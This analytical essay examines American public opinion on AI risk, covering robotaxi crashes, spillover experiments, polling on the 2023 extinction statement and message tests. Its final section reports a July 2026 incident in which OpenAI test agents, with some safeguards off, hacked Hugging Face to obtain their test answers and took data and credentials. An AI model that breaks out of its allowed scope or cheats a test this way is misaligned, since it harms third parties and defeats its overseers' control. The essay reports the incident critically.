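AAA has often attributed the fear of self-driving cars to well-publicised incidents, but its director of automotive engineering, Greg Brannon, told Insurance Journal (2019) that it "could simply be due to a fear of the unknown".

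### Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless rides nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

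National opinion hardly changed. AAA's figure for fear of self-driving cars was two points lower in 2024 than in 2023, and AAA had published the 2023 figure months before the collision. Fear may have risen in San Francisco, where people saw these cars every day, but a national survey would not detect that.

California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways in November 2026 after incidents in which they hurt no one. On 5 November three of the cars drove into a construction zone. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and video of it spread widely. The state imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including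 Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second halt to Californian freeway rides that year.

Regulators distinguished between companies. California let Waymo keep operating when it suspended Cruise in 2023, and in 2026 it restricted only Waymo's freeway driving. AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, so its surveys cannot show whether drivers make the same distinction.

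### What riding in the cars does to fear

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Its analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, which *Fortune* reported that month, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet when the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February, 71% said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

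Self-driving ride services can grow quickly even while most people want to avoid them, because a small share of the public takes the rides. Pew found that 5% of people had ever taken one, and a university survey by Batur and Pendyala at about the same time found that roughly 7% had. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% had recently used such a service.

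In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. But people choose whether to ride, so this gap could exist even if riding changed no one's mind. About five in every 100 Americans have ridden in a driverless car, and two of those five are very or extremely comfortable with it. Overall, seven in 100 Americans are that comfortable, so those two could easily have felt that way before they rode.

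Two other results are better evidence that experience reduces fear. AAA asked passengers on a free driverless shuttle in Las Vegas how the ride had changed their views, and early results showed a 30% increase in positive sentiment, according to The Enterprise, though these passengers had volunteered for the ride. JD Power (2024), a market research company, found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of non-riders in the general population. Among non-riders in cities with robotaxis, the figure was 34%. Enthusiasm for riding cannot explain why this figure is higher than 20%, since the keenest residents would already have ridden and so left the group. But cities with robotaxis may have more residents who like new technology.

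Information seems to build less trust than experience does. JD Power (2026) found that the share of consumers who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, but confidence did not keep pace. More people may also consider using a company's service while the public's impression of the company gets worse, as YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found for Waymo during 2026.

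### Experiments on spillover

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, directly tested whether one company's failure damages trust in another's product, which surveys about crashes cannot easily show. Their 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, used failures in government offices.

In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make mistakes in the same job in Kentucky. Ratings averaged 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap is 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly small. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm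 would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The gaps were almost identical in a nationally representative sample and a sample of technology workers, both of which read about other errors.

Every group in these comparisons read about a failure, so participants might already have believed that algorithms make more mistakes than people. In a later experiment, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were normally wrong, and the gap grew to 0.55 standard deviations. In another, they told some participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If participants had a general dislike of algorithms, that information should not have changed their ratings. The better explanation is that people assume algorithms are all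 alike, although the text was also a strong hint about how to answer. Participants who knew more about AI generalised just as much.

The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm had a human supervisor, as Uber's car did. This is weaker evidence, because participants may have expected the supervisor to catch the errors, whatever they thought of the algorithm.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing instead of error. Some participants read about a human or AI office assistant that intentionally downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. Comparison groups read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software. All participants then rated, again from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

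| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

The first two rows come from an experiment with 720 people. Spillover occurred for both kinds of assistant, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. The other two rows come from a second experiment with 684 people, in which the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. A bad assistant lowered ratings of its whole group when it was an AI but not when it was human. This difference is real but modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors didn't explain.

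"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for the result. Participants' opinion of AIs fell further than their opinion of humans because it started higher. Even after reading about the malicious AI, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to behave immorally.

In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, people who had read about a failed algorithm also said they would be less likely to apply for benefits calculated by an algorithm, by 0.27 standard deviations in one study and 0.55 in another. The researchers did not test whether people in real need would forgo the money.

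### When one failure is evidence about other systems

Generalising more from an AI system than from a person can be sensible, because people have usually encountered fewer AI systems. Suppose you know of ten AI systems, one of which has behaved badly. If an eleventh does too, the rate you have observed rises from 10% to 18%. If you have known a thousand people, 100 of whom behaved badly, one more bad person raises the rate from 10% to only 10.1%. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people generalise more from AI systems because they have too little experience of AI to hold settled views about it.

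Shared design is a stronger reason to treat one system's failure as evidence about others. When a Waymo car strays into a construction zone, every car running the same software may have the same fault, whereas a human driver's mistake is almost no evidence about other drivers. Three Waymo cars did this on one day, which suggests that the fault was shared. Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides in Texas because of events in California follows the same logic. It also applies to AI agents, since thousands can run on a single model and one agent's escape from a test is evidence about the rest.

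One system's failure is much weaker evidence about another system when different organisations built them. Uber's decision to rule out emergency braking, for example, was specific to Uber's car. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies either hire various contractors or build their own algorithms, so participants in the study probably had little reason to expect Kentucky's algorithm to fail because Arkansas's had. However, outsiders often cannot tell which products share a model or supplier, so assuming similarity may be a reasonable precaution until someone shows otherwise.

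People also misjudge machines by judging them as they would a person. In laboratory experiments summarised in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), participants inferred too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and from its successes at tasks humans find hard. For example, a person who tried to overtake a police roadblock would probably be a terrible driver in other ways, but a Waymo car that tries it may still be very good at avoiding pedestrians.

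### How much safer a machine has to be

Many people seem to forgive machines less than they forgive each other. A paper summarised by The Living Library lists this "asymmetrical forgiveness" among the causes of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement even when an algorithm performs better. But the evidence on blame is mixed. Manoli and colleagues cite a study of 248 people who blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. Longoni and colleagues cite other studies in which people found harm to pedestrians more permissible when an automated vehicle caused it.

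Peng Liu and colleagues estimated the standard in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Respondents tolerated the two equally when self-driving vehicles were four to five times as safe. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet that standard, since it makes its cars about five and a half times as safe as human drivers on that measure. If the standard were the main obstacle, far fewer than 71% of Americans should be uncomfortable with self-driving cars.

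Overconfidence doesn't explain the gap either. Fortune (2018) reported that 73% of drivers in an AAA survey before the Tempe crash rated themselves better than average. Drivers who believe this about themselves will see little benefit in a car that only matches the average driver. But even a driver with half the average risk of an injury crash would cut that risk by 64% after switching to a car with Waymo's record.

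A more likely reason is that most people do not know robotaxis' safety record or do not believe it. In a 2023 survey of 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one, nearly 60% thought that robotaxis drove no better than humans, according to Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*. Riders were as doubtful as non-riders. Riding may therefore make people comfortable without persuading them that the car is safer than a human driver, because injury crashes are too rare for passengers to judge the difference from a few trips.

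## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the tests of such messages

People can judge self-driving cars by past crashes and their own rides, but they have nothing comparable for extinction risk from AI, so they depend mostly on what others tell them. The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit organisation, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

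The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders did not sign it. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

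According to its short preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show everyone how many experts took them seriously. Yudkowsky thought fire alarms work in much the same way, but people who hear a fire alarm also know what to do. The statement contained no advice, no date and no account of how AI might kill everyone.

Many Americans were already worried about AI before the 2023 statement on extinction risk was published. Its press release cited a poll in which 61% of respondents thought AI threatened humanity's future. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans felt more threatened by AI in April and May 2023 than in late 2021.

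### What Americans thought of the statement

Three days after the statement's release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities began an online poll of 2,407 American adults. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) estimated in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, though agreement bias may have inflated the 59%. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Although the statement is about priorities, agreement with it measures whether people believe it, not how prominent the issue is in their minds.

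Everyday worry hardly changed between April and June. The share of people who said they worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most fell from 71% to 68%. A randomly chosen person from the June poll would be more worried than one from the April poll about 52% of the time (counting ties as half), where 50% would mean no difference.

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median 15%, a gap that a few high answers can produce. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people saw no chance. In the April poll by Rethink Priorities, which offered answers in words rather than percentages, 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Opinion can't have changed that much in seven weeks, so the format must explain most of the difference. Elsey and Moss themselves doubt that respondents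 fully understood what their percentages implied.

Later polling by Rethink Priorities suggested that some of the public worried about AI risk, but considerably less than about nuclear weapons or climate change.

### Why some people disagreed

For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 342 people who disagreed with the statement explained why in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers by theme, and one answer could fall under several themes.

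| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that other threats should rank above AI, which people can believe without thinking AI is safe. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% against 28%), and climate change was a frequent example. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and some of them might have accepted a statement without it.

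Those who said "not yet" often seemed to assume that nobody needs to work on a danger before it exists. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". This is an example of the false-alarm effect in one person, whose original warning gave no date.

The sample was fairly young, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population, so the order of the reasons is more reliable than the percentages. People may also have come up with their reasons after deciding how they felt.

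### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The figures for all adults come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and those by age come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| More concerned than excited | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
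|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the national rise came in the eight months before August 2023. During those months, the statement and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development were both published, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. Pew's figures cannot separate the effects of these events. The statement was probably not the main cause, since everyday worry changed so little between Rethink Priorities' polls in April and June.

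Greater awareness of AI does not explain the rise by itself either. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned, at 47% against 58%, so people moving into that group should have lowered the national figure.

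The national figure then stayed level for three years while AI improved greatly, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), by contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

Neither question mentions extinction. A person worried about losing a job to AI and a person worried about human survival would give Pew the same answer, so the 52% can't be compared with the 73% who told the Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026 that they were concerned about survival.

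Americans are also unusually worried. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that when people in 25 countries were asked the same question in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited. The United States was near the top, at about half, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives the lowest figure as 16%, in South Korea. The experiments on extinction messages all took place in the United States or Britain, and their results might well have been different in a less worried country such as South Korea.

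In a poll from the early summer of 2026, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction seem to have been barely more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in 18 of all other voters who ranked AI that highly. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded.

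People rank AI higher when a pollster asks about the future. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

### The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some critics think warnings like the 2023 statement do damage. The editors of the journal *Nature* wrote in an editorial that June, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." In the conclusion, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, they called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same demand in the title of a magazine article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That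 over the End-of-Humanity Hype". The harms these critics have in mind include biased decisions about people's lives, deepfake pornography and misinformation.

The objection predates the statement. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk does not necessarily lie there. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a charge from critics concerned with poorer countries that rich countries' talk of existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The same article reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers. Some critics also suspect that talk of existential risk benefits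 technology companies, presumably because it draws lawmakers' attention away from regulating systems already on sale.

The Center for AI Safety had tried to preempt this criticism. It wrote in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms AI was already causing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the risks people were already dealing with. Whether society can address both these harms and extinction risk depends on which resource is supposedly scarce. Critics variously mean public worry, news coverage, lawmakers' time and research funding, and the argument could be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

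### Testing whether worry is limited

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants recruited online, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

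Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

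Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. If the critics were right about worry, the existential headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate risks. The table shows how ratings changed compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
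|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
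| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four to fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

The existential headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of existential harm, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the seven results for immediate harms was in the direction the critics expected. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower after reading about existential threats, with an adjusted P value just above the significance threshold. Taken alone, that result would have given the critics some support.

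The third experiment repeated the question and found a slight rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. The simple average of the two experiments' results is a fall of about 0.15 points. The experiments therefore don't rule out a very small distraction effect, but they are hard to reconcile with a large one.

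Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction. The ten-point scale may have too little room at the top, or people may give high ratings to anything that sounds bad. Either would make the impact ratings imprecise, and the only result that favours the critics is based on those ratings.

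A survey covering a wider range of risks fits the idea that people do not have a fixed amount of worry. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked American voters and AI experts about 18 risks, ranging from bias and misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more serious than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that policies would reassure the public best if they balanced efforts across all the risks.

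Hoes and Gilardi's participants, however, did not have to choose between risks and could give every one a 10. A newspaper editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move something else off it, and a legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one day less for deepfakes. To test those versions of the objection, researchers would have to count articles, hearings or grants before and after extinction became a popular subject, rather than survey readers. Hoes's own claim was similarly limited. In Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

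By February 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably seen the extinction argument in the news. If months of coverage had already drawn their attention away from present harms, all four groups would have started from the same lowered level, and five more headlines might have added little. The comparison measures only the effect of this additional exposure, within minutes of reading.

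### Which messages people find compelling

Even if talk of extinction does no harm to other causes, it may not get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it does not. Most of them work for organisations that try to influence the public or policy, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and that they now think they are unusual in this.

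In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A respondent who finished the test therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages.

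Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme in all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Making people choose removes agreement bias, but it makes the scores purely relative. One theme would come last even if every one of the 18 messages would lead nine in ten people to write to their representative, or if none of the messages moved anybody. The test shows that Americans find messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but it doesn't measure how many people either would mobilise.

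Nobody in the test signed or sent anything, so it did not show whether the messages lead people to act. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore do more to worry people than to create public pressure.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the theme's messages as best and worst equally often. Other writers might also have written better messages about extinction.

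Search records are closer to behaviour than poll answers are, since people search without being asked to. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly when the statement came out and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting mobilisation. Even so, the reports of Raine's death seem to have prompted more people to search for information about AI rules than all the experts' warnings had.

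Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first explanation fits the results badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, and focus groups discussing children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves. People seem able to attend to death when they can picture how it happens. That favours the third explanation, although Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects. Their test also came before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which gave people a real event to picture.

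They recommend starting with harms people already care about and working towards rules that cover larger ones. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could just as easily end with an age limit on chatbots.

### The Harvard book event

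A longer and more personal form of the warning seems to persuade some people, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey that attendees answered before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies continued developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

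The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range as its value. Any rise from 50% therefore had to take the median to 70%, and a few changed answers near the middle of the group were enough to do this. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

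Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts tend to lower their estimates, but the difference between the two groups is what you would expect if the arguments themselves partly caused the increases, since experts had presumably heard them before.

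This audience was unrepresentative of the public. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and 93% of them agreed with the 2023 statement before Soares spoke. In a national poll of voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 only about 40% did. The survey respondents were also self-selected, because only half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Anyone who found the talk unconvincing and left early is missing from the results.

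The study also had no control group. Kestin and Soares could have randomly chosen some of the people who wanted to attend, sent them to a lecture on another subject, and given them the same two surveys. An hour is too short for outside news to have mattered much, so something in the room probably caused the change. It might have been the arguments, politeness towards the speaker, the mood of a sympathetic audience, or just an hour spent thinking about a hard question. Kestin and Soares mention social pressure as a possibility and point out that anonymous answers reduce it but don't remove it. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later.

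### Fear and advice

Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 papers on fear appeals, with about 27,000 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they also told people what they could do, and when they recommended something people need to do only once. In an earlier meta-analysis, Witte and Allen (2000) found that frightening messages with convincing advice changed behaviour most, while frightening messages with weak advice produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

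The results on AI are mostly consistent with this. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the evening at Harvard both modestly increased people's belief in the risk of extinction, on average. If fear had made people defensive, they might have rejected the idea instead. But avoidance may be more common outside experiments.

The extinction messages have lacked advice on how to help. The 2023 statement did not include a request to readers, and none of the tests compared an extinction message that suggested an action with the same message without one. Nobody knows, therefore, whether these messages mobilise few people because extinction is too remote or because readers can't see how to help. A researcher could find out by giving everyone the same text, adding a letter to their representative for a random half, and counting how many people in each group send one.

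Even good advice might achieve less for AI than it has for health, because one person's actions barely change their own risk from AI. Smokers know that quitting reduces their own risk, but a voter who writes a letter about AI has to believe that thousands of others will write too for the letter to seem worthwhile.

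## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to their test. OpenAI had given them hacking problems and switched off some of their usual safeguards, but nobody told them to attack another company. An expert in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* compared the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the room for the weekend and coming back to find the student gone. The agents took some private data and login details but did no physical harm.

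The break-in gave campaigners their first real event to cite when warning about extinction from AI. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If visible incidents make people take AI risk more seriously, this one should have had some effect on the public.

### What the public could have known and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose AI agent was responsible. The remaining details came out over six weeks.

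| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its own models did it during a test |
| 28 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI publish further details |
| 2 August | CBS News carries an interview with Hugging Face's chief executive |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account, and outside investigators publish theirs |

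National news outlets covered the break-in early. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on 20 July, before OpenAI admitted its models' involvement. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the admission on the day OpenAI made it. The conservative *Washington Examiner* published *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) a day later, so conservatives could have read about the break-in in an outlet they trusted. In CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026), the chief executive described the attack as "very weird and unprecedented".

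Few details were available at first. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that calls were growing for OpenAI to explain how the break-in had happened. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published the fullest independent account, at 91 pages, on the same day that OpenAI published its own. The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that interest in the attack "roared back to life" the following weekend.

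People disagreed about what the break-in meant. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* covered the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models were. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argued that people were responsible because they had trained the models to find security weaknesses, aimed them at a hacking test and removed the safeguards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead described the agents' message board as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics replied that this drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security. A writer for Fortune (2026) accepted their point but thought Patel's comparison helped non-experts understand the attack.

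This argument may have reached few people. Most participants in focus groups held in August had not heard of the break-in, even though CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in an announcement for an event on 24 August that reports of escaping AI models had "dominated recent headlines".

### Engagious's focus groups

Engagious, an American firm that tests political and commercial messages, ran the groups. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down to show how they react to each line of a script as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, both with conservative and liberal men and women.

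The script was meant to build support for AI safety rules. It began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risks and ended with six government measures. These included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended much the same order in 2025.

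In July, Engagious based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in, which it reports had "a sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as conjecture or fearmongering, and many were horrified.

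Engagious says it used a new script because the full extent of the incident came to light between the two rounds, but the dates fit this only loosely. OpenAI had admitted responsibility a week before the July groups met, and it published its full account six days after the last August group. Engagious could have used a shorter version of the story in July. The biggest difference between the rounds was what the script told participants, since few of them had heard the news on their own.

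Participants in July had supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The break-in therefore made a future danger more believable to people who already supported them. That could still matter if it made people care more about the issue or become more willing to act, but Engagious does not report measuring either.

Supporters of the measures also had reservations. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey or that government could enforce anything, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that domestic rules would not bind China, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

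In the August groups, people compared the break-in to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. But the August script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and Engagious accepts that this may have prompted the comparisons.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because other people thought of films and novels without it. One reader commented beneath Hugging Face's first notice that the attack was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI's announcement sounded more like science fiction than a technical report. A week later, a reporter for Fortune (2026) called Hugging Face's 23-page follow-up a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". These people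 had a strong interest in technology, so we can't infer from their remarks how often the August participants would have made the comparison unprompted.

### Why the focus groups are weak evidence of cause

Engagious made at least four changes to its script between July and August. It dropped the company heads, added the break-in, acknowledged Hollywood, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the much higher-scoring claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the August script more persuasive.

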